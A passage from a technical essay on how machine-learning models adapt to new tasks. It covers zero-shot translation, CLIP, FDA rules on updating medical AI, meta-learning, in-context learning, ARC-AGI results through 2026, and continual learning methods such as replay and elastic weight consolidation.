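The quality was usable but clearly below that of ordinary methods. The table gives the BLEU scores for Portuguese to Spanish.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
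| Two steps, through English | 30.91 |
| Separate model trained on all available Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Second zero-shot model after further training on some Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

Spanish and Japanese are much less closely related, and zero-shot translation from Spanish to Japanese scored 9.14, about half the 18.00 that the same network scored when translating through English.

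To find out why zero-shot translation worked, Johnson and colleagues plotted the internal values of another network as it translated 74 sentences between English, Japanese and Korean. Sentences with the same meaning mostly clustered together, whatever the languages. This suggests that the network had learned a partly shared representation of meaning, which would let it combine a language it had learned to translate from with one it had learned to translate into. In the Portuguese–Spanish model, however, the internal values for many zero-shot translations fell in a separate region. The further a translation's values were from those for a trained direction, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.42).

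Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues acted on a similar diagnosis in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2019) by adding terms to the loss that push the network to represent a sentence the same way in every language. Zero-shot translation then matched the two-step method for the first time on a standard English–French–German benchmark.

Judged by whether anyone built a dataset for the task, this is a real but narrow exception to the criticism. The source language must have appeared as input during training and the target language as output, so the network cannot take on an entirely new language. People also wrote all of the sentence pairs it learned from. The last row of the table shows how much a little direct data still helped. The multilingual model slightly outscored the separate model after training on a tenth as many Portuguese–Spanish pairs.

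GPT-2, the second exception, appeared in February 2019, five months before Szlam and colleagues published the criticism. It also attempted tasks besides translation and summarising without a dataset. On CoQA, a test of answering a series of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 and matched or beat three of the four baseline systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. The best purpose-built system was close to the human score of 89. Without a passage to consult, GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems designed for such questions answered 30 to 50% correctly.

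Most of these performances were poor, and someone who needed a translator or a question-answering system in July 2019 would still have trained one for the purpose. That defence of the criticism began to weaken in 2020 with GPT-3, which did much better when its input included a few examples of the task.

The third exception, OpenAI's CLIP, removed the fixed list of names from image classification. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how they trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. In each batch, the networks had to work out which caption belonged to which image. To classify a photograph, a user types in the candidate names. The text network turns "a photo of an okapi" into a list of numbers, $t_k$, and the score is

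$$z_k = \tau \, \frac{h \cdot t_k}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant fixed after training. This is close to the classifier's formula, with $t_k$ in place of the weights $w_k$. The numbers that an engineer would otherwise have to fit to labelled okapi photographs now come from typing a phrase.

CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of photographs on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-category benchmark, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled images. That matched the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all of them. But CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, while networks trained for that task score over 99%. Radford, Kim and colleagues found almost no images resembling those digits in CLIP's training data. Its flexibility therefore depended on the range of images it had trained on.

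CLIP can still choose only among the names the user types, because its probabilities sum to one over those names. If nobody types "okapi", it may again classify an okapi as a zebra. People also wrote the 400 million captions it was trained on, though hardly any of them meant to label data for a classifier. The human-source claim therefore holds for CLIP's training data as a whole, but CLIP doesn't need new labelled images for each new set of names.

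### Why medical software stays fixed

Many models in use in 2026 still have fixed outputs and weights, sometimes because their makers and regulators prefer this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that reads scans, and has set out in detail what may change in such a product.

A manufacturer generally has to resubmit an authorised device for review before making a significant change to it. In December 2022, Congress added an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA's Jessica Paulsen described this route as "fully optional".

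The FDA explained what it expects from AI products in its nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued under the same title in August 2025. An international forum of regulators now has its own guidance on such plans for software, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2026 article from the insurer Medmarc.

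The 2024 guidance applies to devices ranging from those the manufacturer updates once a year or less, which the FDA calls "primarily 'locked'", to those that adapt continuously to new data during use. StarFish Medical, a device-design firm, reports that the 2025 version still covers manual and automatic updates. But the FDA is more cautious about automatic ones. It promises only to "consider" plans that include them, notes that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software can change by itself.

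The changes must keep the device within its intended use, whoever makes them. The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy and accepting images from another make of scanner. A device's indications for use specify the conditions and patients it is for, and the agency thinks it would be difficult to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective after most changes to them. A device with a plan can therefore get more accurate at its existing task, but a new task will normally require people to gather new evidence and make a new submission. This is very nearly the limitation described in the 2019 complaint, but here it is deliberate. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

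One reason to keep a model fixed is that a test measures only one set of weights. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test scans right, its true accuracy on similar scans is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Once the weights change, that estimate applies to a model no longer in use. Repeating the same test every night is a poor solution, because a manufacturer that keeps whichever update scores best will gradually select updates that suit those 1,000 scans. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data and, in general, to collect it at several sites.

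Fixed weights also make it easier to assign responsibility. After a missed tumour, investigators can find out which version of the software read the scan, who tested it and who approved it. If the software had been learning from a hospital's own records, the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the hospital or whoever labelled those records. Two hospitals could also run different models under one product name. The FDA asks manufacturers to say whether updates will be the same on every device or vary by site, and to explain what would justify a local change.

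If the weights and settings are unchanged, an investigator can normally run the model on the same scan again and get the same output. A doctor comparing measurements taken a year apart also needs to know that any difference comes from the patient and not from an update to the model.

These reasons support keeping a model fixed between tests, but not permanently. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, the input distribution $P$ changes and the score $S_T(f)$ can fall even though the weights stay the same. The FDA's plans are a compromise that allows retraining on new data in steps that people have approved beforehand. They show that a frozen model can be a reasonable choice, even where engineers know how to make it learn, more than they answer the criticism.

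The compromise is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images and can take on many tasks without retraining, so freezing a chatbot's weights does not confine it to one use. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the features that concern the agency, including open-ended inputs, different outputs for similar prompts, and changes caused by updates to the underlying model. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices. The paper has no regulatory force and contains 26 questions for the public (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). On 1 October the agency listed draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical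 robots next year*, 2026).

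## Meta-learning and in-context learning: adapting to a new task from a few examples

A chatbot with frozen weights can still take on new tasks because its training prepared it for ones that nobody had listed. Researchers pursue this kind of preparation deliberately in meta-learning, an idea that goes back to the 1980s. They train a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Meta-learning answers the criticism more directly than transfer learning does, because its training objective is the ability to take on a new task.

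### Two loops of learning

Ordinary training repeats a loop of predicting, measuring the loss and adjusting the weights. Meta-learning puts that loop inside a second one. The inner loop learns a single task from a few examples. The outer loop measures how well that worked and improves the inner loop's starting point.

In the best-known method, MAML (short for model-agnostic meta-learning), the outer loop improves the starting weights. Finn and colleagues describe it as treating entire tasks as training examples. Each round begins by drawing some tasks $\mathcal{T}_i$ from a distribution of tasks $p(\mathcal{T})$. For each one, the program takes a gradient step from the shared starting weights $\theta$, using only $K$ examples:

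$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta)$$

It then tests each adapted set of weights $\theta_i'$ on fresh examples of the same task, and moves the shared start in the direction that lowers the total of those test losses:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta_i'})$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second slope is taken with respect to the original $\theta$, so the calculation has to run back through the first step, which takes extra computation. The finished weights only need to be one small step away from being good at each task, and need not be good at any of them before that step.

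A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show what this does. Let the loss on a task be $(w-c)^2$, where $c$ is the right answer for that task, and let $\alpha = 0.25$. The slope is $2(w-c)$, so one step gives

$$w' = w - 0.25 \times 2(w-c) = \frac{w+c}{2}$$

which is halfway to $c$. Halving the distance divides the loss by four. Suppose there are two training tasks, $c=1$ and $c=3$. The outer loop then minimises $\frac{1}{4}(w-1)^2 + \frac{1}{4}(w-3)^2$, and the best start is $w=2$. From there the loss on each task is 1 before the step and 0.25 after it.

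On an unseen task, $c=10$, one step takes the same model's $w$ from 2 to 6 and leaves a loss of 16. Three more steps bring the loss down to 0.25, so the model can still learn this task, but meta-training has not prepared it to do so quickly. Which tasks it can learn quickly depends on the range of tasks that somebody chose for training. Learning the new task also requires the slope of its loss, which depends on $c$, so the signal claim (nothing improves at a task without something that distinguishes better from worse) holds here too.

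Ordinary training on both tasks at once would also have ended at $w=2$. The two methods give different results when some tasks are quicker to learn than others. If the second loss were $2(w-3)^2$, its slope would be twice as steep, and one step would reach 3 from any starting point. Ordinary training would then end at $w = 7/3$, which leaves a loss of about 0.44 on the first task after one step. MAML would end at $w=1$, where the first task needs no learning and the second needs one step, so the loss after that step is zero on both.

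The same procedure works with a reward function in place of labels. Finn and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on many mazes that must find the exit of a new one after a few attempts. In a standard image test, a network is given one photograph of each of five unfamiliar kinds of object and must sort further photographs among them. MAML got 48.7% right, a leading result in 2017, where guessing would get 20%.

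Later work suggested that the inner loop contributed less than it had seemed to. In 2019 Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found that a MAML-trained network did about as well on new image tasks when only its last layer could change as when every layer could. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore came from reusable features, which Szlam and colleagues had already conceded.

### In-context learning since GPT-3

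In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the input, with the weights unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made it famous. The model had 175 billion weights and was trained, like GPT-2, to predict the next word. Its developers, Tom Brown and colleagues, described pretraining on a huge body of text as the outer loop of meta-learning and reading a prompt as the inner loop.

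On the French-to-English test where GPT-2 had scored 11.5, GPT-3 scored 21.2 from an instruction alone, 33.7 with one example translation in the prompt, and 39.2 with a few dozen. When shown some worked sums, it also added two-digit numbers without error and got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but less than 10% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found 17 of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. They left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from its prompt or recognising ones it had met in training.

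Two later changes widened the range of tasks. Developers began fine-tuning language models to follow instructions, so a plain description often replaced the examples. The maximum prompt length also grew, from about 2,000 word fragments for GPT-3 to more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and some 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model's training data contained almost no Kalamang, but with these materials it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them. Google's 2016 translator could not translate a language absent from its training. A follow-up study by Seth Aycock and colleagues traced nearly all of the materials' benefit to the translated examples rather than the grammatical explanations.

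### What happens inside the network

Language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. At each position in a text, attention compares a "query" with a "key" for every earlier position, then adds up those positions' "values", giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a simple mechanism called an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. If an unusual surname has come after "Mrs" once in a story, the head predicts it at the next "Mrs". These heads form during a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing them from very small models removes most of that ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the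 ability appear together.

Attention can also carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$ with a linear rule, $y = v \cdot x$. Start from $v=0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error (halved, to keep the formula tidy). That gives $v = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

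This is a simplified form of attention in which $x$ is the query, the $x_i$ are the keys and the $y_i$ are the values. The temporary $v$ exists only in the network's activations, and its weights don't change. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that small transformers trained on such problems learn nearly this solution. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do anything similar with ordinary text.

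Other experiments suggest that in-context learning is closer to retrieval. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues recorded the output of a few attention heads while a model read pairs of opposites, averaged it, and added the result to the model's internal values on a prompt that had no examples. The model then produced opposites, so the examples had apparently selected a function that the network already contained. Sewon Min and colleagues had found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification tasks, which is hard to explain if models learn from those labels. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were marked "negative", the largest models followed the reversed rule and small models mostly did not. Models seem to both retrieve functions they already have and learn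 from the examples, and larger models can make more use of the information in the examples.

### How varied the training tasks must be

Artificial tasks let researchers control exactly what a model is trained on. Allan Raventós and colleagues did this in 2023 with linear rules, each defined by eight numbers. A small transformer received up to 16 noisy input-output pairs produced by one rule and had to predict the next output. The team varied the number of different rules in the training data, from a handful to about a million, and tested the model on rules that were not in the training data.

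When trained on few rules, the model answered using whichever of them best fitted the examples, even when the actual rule was new. This strategy is close to optimal on the training data but works badly on new rules. At around 16,000 training rules, the model began to match ridge regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a linear rule from scratch, and it handled unseen rules about as well as familiar ones. The change is striking because memorising the training rules would still have given a slightly lower loss.

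Louis Kirsch and colleagues found a similar progression with images in 2022. They created new classification tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. Models trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on more could identify a task they had seen before, and only those trained on many thousands could learn an unfamiliar task from its examples.

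Training on enough different tasks can therefore turn a model that recalls tasks it has seen into one that works out new ones, but only within a family of tasks. The new rules in Raventós's experiment were still linear and had eight numbers. When Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers on several families of functions, the models chose well between the families but failed on functions that mixed two of them. This is a more general form of the $c=10$ problem. Language models benefit in practice from the enormous number of families in the text people have written, and nobody has a good way to measure where that range ends.

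### Why the 2019 verdict on language models failed

Within a year of the 2019 proposal, GPT-3 had shown that Szlam and colleagues were wrong to class language models as inflexible. The same weights could translate, add and answer questions, and a user with no engineering training could switch between these tasks by writing a sentence or a few examples.

Several dozen translated sentences in a prompt are still a new dataset that a human built, so the 2019 wording is literally defensible. But the criticism matters much less when the dataset takes a few minutes to type, because that is only a small obstacle to a new task, and current models usually need only a description of the task. The claim about frozen weights remained correct, since no prompt changed GPT-3's weights.

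### Chollet's objection

François Chollet thinks this kind of flexibility is mostly an illusion. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data and therefore "a kind of database", which stays fixed once training ends and can only be used to look things up. On this account, a language model has collected millions of small text-processing programs as a by-product of predicting words. A prompt is the address of one of these programs, and examples in the prompt help to find it. The model is "helpless" when a problem has no close equivalent in its training data, however easy the problem may be.

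Chollet gives an example from the first months of ChatGPT. When asked whether ten kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers, it answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to a well-known trick question about equal weights. Developers later fixed that prompt. Chollet writes that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and supplying better answers, a game of "whack-a-mole" that doesn't fix the cause. If he is right, the human-source claim would still describe these models well, because the engineers who once built a dataset for each new task would now be patching a single dataset for all of them.

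Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, first released in 2019, to test for the missing ability. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles should help little. Chollet reports that models grew roughly 50,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, but their scores rose only from 0% to about 10%, while people would easily exceed 95%. This was good evidence that making the models of the time bigger did not make them much better at novel problems.

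But frozen weights are a weak reason to conclude that a model is only retrieving what it learned in training. A computer's processor is also fixed when it leaves the factory, yet it can run programs written later, because its behaviour depends on what is in memory as well as on its circuits. A transformer's behaviour likewise depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and Raventós's models did handle rules that they could not have stored. Even if they did so by retrieving ridge regression, that is a method of learning from examples, and a model that has stored such a method can do more than look up answers.

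### Training during the test

One reply to Chollet is test-time training, in which a model updates weights by taking gradient steps on the examples in the problem it is trying to solve. Three pairs of grids are very little data, so the method has to generate more exercises from them. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT did this by hiding one pair at a time for the model to predict from the others, then rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids to make more exercises. For each puzzle, they trained a small set of extra weights on these exercises, used them to answer the puzzle, and then discarded them. With this method, a language model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of ARC puzzles, several times its score without the extra training.

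Every leading entry in the 2024 ARC competition either trained at test time or searched through many candidate solutions, and Chollet presents both as remedies for the static database. Late that year OpenAI's o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepted this as a sign of "genuine fluid intelligence" but objected to the cost. By then, the criticism that models cannot adapt to new tasks still applied to a network that answers at once, but no longer to a system that uses the same network to search.

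Test-time training can also work without a pretrained model. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a new network on each puzzle, using no other data. According to ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the competitions, it solves roughly 20 to 34% of the first generation of puzzles and about 4% of the harder second generation. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains on all of the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and the model scored 7% on the second generation.

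These small systems are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that a network can only return what its makers put in. They have no large body of text to draw on, so their training signal comes from the person who designed each puzzle and drew its example grids. The training exercises are rearrangements of that person's work.

### The ARC-AGI results of 2026

The second generation, ARC-AGI-2, was largely solved within about a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents each. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

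ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a better test of the criticism because it gives no examples or instructions. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game with no more actions than people needed on their first try. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score on the non-public games, at 7.78%.

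Scores then rose very quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the model, from two different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness lets the model keep notes as it plays. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores from September and three newer models' scores as Faisal reports them in December.

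| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play.

The gap between the columns started an argument over whether the model or the harness deserves the credit. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This is partly right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had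 got past the first. But tripling a low score does not bring it to 99.9%, and the newer models also score far higher on the foundation's own harness, so the models must have improved as well.

How the credit is divided hardly matters for the 2019 criticism, because preserving a model's reasoning changes no weights, and neither harness contains a dataset or reward function for any particular game. The same is true of the system that Zeng, Wang and colleagues built around existing models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes each game's mechanism as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. The 99% score is for the public games. A stronger model replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted.

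*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours, using an open model on one graphics processor with no internet connection. The agent tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The model's weights are not trained on the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its context or those files.

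Chollet's prediction that a model will be helpless without a direct equivalent in its training data has therefore failed, at least for systems that can reason at length and keep notes. These agents probably do retrieve general habits of investigation, such as changing one thing at a time, and a defender of the prediction might count that against them, but people rely on such habits too. Chollet himself argues that nothing is ever wholly without precedent and that intelligence consists in recombining familiar pieces on the spot, which the systems of late 2026 can do.

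The result has limits, partly because developers can practise on the public games, which makes the format familiar even when the rules are new. An ARC-AGI-3 agent also has to discover the goal, but a designer set that goal, and the game shows when a level is complete. Discovering a goal is harder than being told it, but the agent is still not choosing its own goal, which a standard model cannot do according to the self-direction claim.

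### Whether the human objective has only moved up a level

People still design part of the training in all of these systems. For MAML, they choose the distribution of tasks and the outer loss. For language models, they choose the training text, the next-word objective and, in current models, the rewards added afterwards. The human-built objective has arguably moved from the inner loop to the outer one. How much that matters depends on how wide a range of tasks one outer objective can prepare a system for, and on whether a machine could take over the outer loop too.

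A result published in *Nature* in 2025 is a step towards the second. Reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the one that trained the Atari player, contain an update rule that turns experience into changes in the agent's predictions and policy. People usually design these rules, but Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine discover one. Their system has a second network, the meta-network, which takes in a sequence of an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the meta-network can use them in whatever way helps. A population of agents learns to play games under the current rule while the outer loop adjusts the meta-network in the direction that increases the agents' total reward.

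The rule discovered on 57 Atari games scored an average of 13.86 over the middle half of those games, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. That beat every rule designed by people. It also outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its discovery. Finding the rule took about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments. A rule discovered on a larger set of 103 environments did better on unfamiliar tasks. Raventós and Kirsch found the same effect of variety on a much smaller scale.

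So a machine can produce a better way of learning than people had, and it works on tasks outside its training set. But the meta-network can only express rules of a certain form, because people chose its inputs and outputs. The search cannot reach a fundamentally different idea of what reinforcement learning should be unless someone first widens the range of rules the network can express. The search also follows a gradient in small steps, so it is poor at finding ideas that look worse before they look better. Most importantly for the criticism, the system finds a way to pursue reward, but the reward itself has to be supplied. This is easy in games, which have a score, but for many jobs outside games it is hard to write a reward that captures what people want.

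Dupoux and colleagues want the outer loop to shape a whole learner. Their design divides learning into two systems. System A learns from observation, as infants do when they attune to the sounds of their native language. It handles large amounts of data well but cannot select what to observe next and has trouble distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns from action, as infants do when they learn to walk. It can find new solutions by trial and error but needs a great many trials and a well-specified reward.

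System A and System B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. For instance, System A can compress what the agent sees into a few useful quantities, which leaves System B with far less to search through. Dupoux and colleagues cite an Atari-playing agent that learned from pixels compressed this way and did as well as one given a hand-coded description of the game.

System M is a controller that would control when each system is used and which data pass between them, which engineers now do by hand. Dupoux and colleagues propose building it with two nested loops. The inner loop is the lifetime of a single learner. The outer loop corresponds to evolution, and tunes System M and the starting states of A and B so that learners do well over their lifetimes. This is MAML's structure on a much larger scale, with a lifetime of experience in place of one gradient step, and it also depends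 on the range of lives tried in the outer loop.

If the design worked, a person would set the objective once, and the learner would then find its own data and choose the order in which to study it. The claim that the objective comes from people would still hold for the fitness function that guides the outer loop, but it would no longer imply that each new task needs an engineer. Language models already achieve part of this more crudely, by training on one objective and a very large amount of text.

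## Continual learning: learning after deployment

A model normally loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends. Continual learning aims for changes that last. *Hypnos* (2026), a paper on hardware for learning on small devices, defines the problem as optimising a single set of weights over a sequence of tasks while preserving performance on the earlier ones. Ordinary training assumes that all the data are available at the start and come from an unchanging distribution, but a deployed system receives data over time, and their distribution changes.

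Four months before Szlam and colleagues recorded the criticism, *Continual Learning in Practice* (2019) described "a critical flaw" in the usual way of deploying models. Data change, so the checks a model passed at deployment stop being valid. The paper proposed "zero touch" machine learning, in which a supervising program would monitor deployed models and retrain them without manual maintenance. Such a system would make false the claim that a model's weights stay frozen after deployment. Whether it would escape the rest of the criticism depends on where it gets the information to learn from.

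### New tasks, new domains and new classes

In 2022 Gido van de Ven and colleagues distinguished three settings for continual learning. Suppose a network learns handwritten digits in five batches: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. In task-incremental learning, the network receives each image's batch number, so it only has to choose between two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the batch number, but the possible outputs are the same for every batch, such as "even" and "odd". In class-incremental learning, the list of possible outputs grows, and by the end the network has to choose among all ten digits.

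In the task definition $(P, \mathcal{Y}, m)$, new domains change the inputs $P$ and new classes enlarge the set of outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. New classes can appear as a factory keeps running. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) uses recordings of 270 welding cycles, sorted by the state of the tool and the surface. The classes for damaged tools arrive after the others because tools break only after some use.

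The right answer to an old input can also change, which alters $m$. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns requests into settings for a computing platform. As prices and workloads drift, the best settings for the same request change. The model then has to forget some of its old answers, and a method that preserved all earlier behaviour would keep it choosing outdated settings.

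### Catastrophic forgetting

The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated in 1989. They trained a small network on sums involving 1 until it answered them correctly, and then on sums involving 2. After a few passes through the new sums, it had largely forgotten the old ones. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), this happens because tuning the weights to new examples destroys the configuration that gave correct answers to the old ones.

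A model with a single weight $w$ illustrates why training on a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Suppose the old task needs $w=0$ and the loss on the new task is $(w-2)^2$. Gradient descent moves $w$ to 2, and performance on the old task suffers because the new loss doesn't depend on it. The weight was the only record of what the old task required, and training has overwritten it.

### Replay

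The simplest remedy is to keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones. If $\theta_{k-1}$ are the weights after the previous stage, $D_k$ is the new batch of data and $M_k$ is the store of old examples, then

$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, D_k, M_k)$$

where $U$ is whatever training procedure the engineers use. This is replay, and even a small store helps. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) tested it on networks that predict airflow around cars. When the researchers adapted a network to new designs while replaying a tenth of the old training cases, its errors on the old kind of car were 16 to 21% lower than without replay. Replaying all the old cases cut the errors by 36 to 42%. Choosing the stored cases for their variety was barely better than picking them at random.

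Replay also works for language models. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model trained in five successive stages ended 6.16 points below one trained on all the data together. Replay recovered 3.80 to 6.09 of those points, depending on how much was used. Engineers who keep the old data can therefore avoid most of the forgetting.

A system can't always keep the old examples it needs for replay. The store grows with the number of classes, and on a small device, fetching the examples from memory can use far more energy than the computation, according to *Hypnos*. Replay also protects only what is in the store. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), researchers had a small language model learn from its users' feedback and replay recent lessons. The model still forgot, because the lessons covered its skills unevenly.

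### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method in 2017 that does not store old examples. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is weight $i$'s value at the end of the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's overall strength. $F_i$ measures how important the weight is to the old task. Before discarding the old data, the program estimates $F_i$ by taking the slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, squaring it, and averaging the squares over many examples. If small changes to a weight strongly affect the network's answers, $F_i$ is large and the weight becomes hard to change.

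For the single weight, write $s = \lambda F$. The old value is 0, so training minimises

$$(w-2)^2 + \frac{s}{2}\,w^2$$

Setting the slope, $2(w-2) + sw$, to zero gives $w = 4/(2+s)$. Suppose the true loss on the old task is $w^2$.

| $s$ | Final $w$ | Loss on new task | Loss on old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 3.24 | 0.04 |

With $s=2$ the penalty is exactly $w^2$, so it fully replaces the missing old data, and $w$ ends where training on both tasks together would put it. In a real network the penalty only approximates the old loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from the values learned on the old task.

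One weight cannot solve both tasks, but a network has many weights. Suppose a second weight $v$ has no effect on the old task, and the new loss is $(w+v-2)^2$. If both weights start at zero, plain gradient descent moves each to 1, which solves the new task but needlessly harms performance on the old one. With any penalty on $w$, the best solution is $w=0$ and $v=2$, which solves both tasks perfectly. Elastic weight consolidation therefore relies on spare capacity, meaning weights that hardly affect the old tasks.

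Kirkpatrick and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation to train one network on ten Atari games in sequence. The network learned many of the games without forgetting the others, but it did not play as well as ten separate networks. The method does much worse with new classes. In van de Ven's digit experiments, it scored about 99% when the network knew which pair of digits to choose between, but only about 20% when it had to choose among all ten. A network that recognises only the last two digits it learned would also score about 20%. Methods that replayed old images, or generated imitations of them, scored around 90%. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compared methods on software that detects network intrusions. Elastic weight consolidation gave moderate protection but made the model slower to adapt, and replay was one of the two most reliable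 methods.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can become bad at learning even if it forgets nothing. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the researchers tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not affect the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

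In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to a hundred, keeping all the earlier images in the training set. It ended up about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same hundred. Because the first network had complete replay, this result is evidence against the idea that replay is enough.

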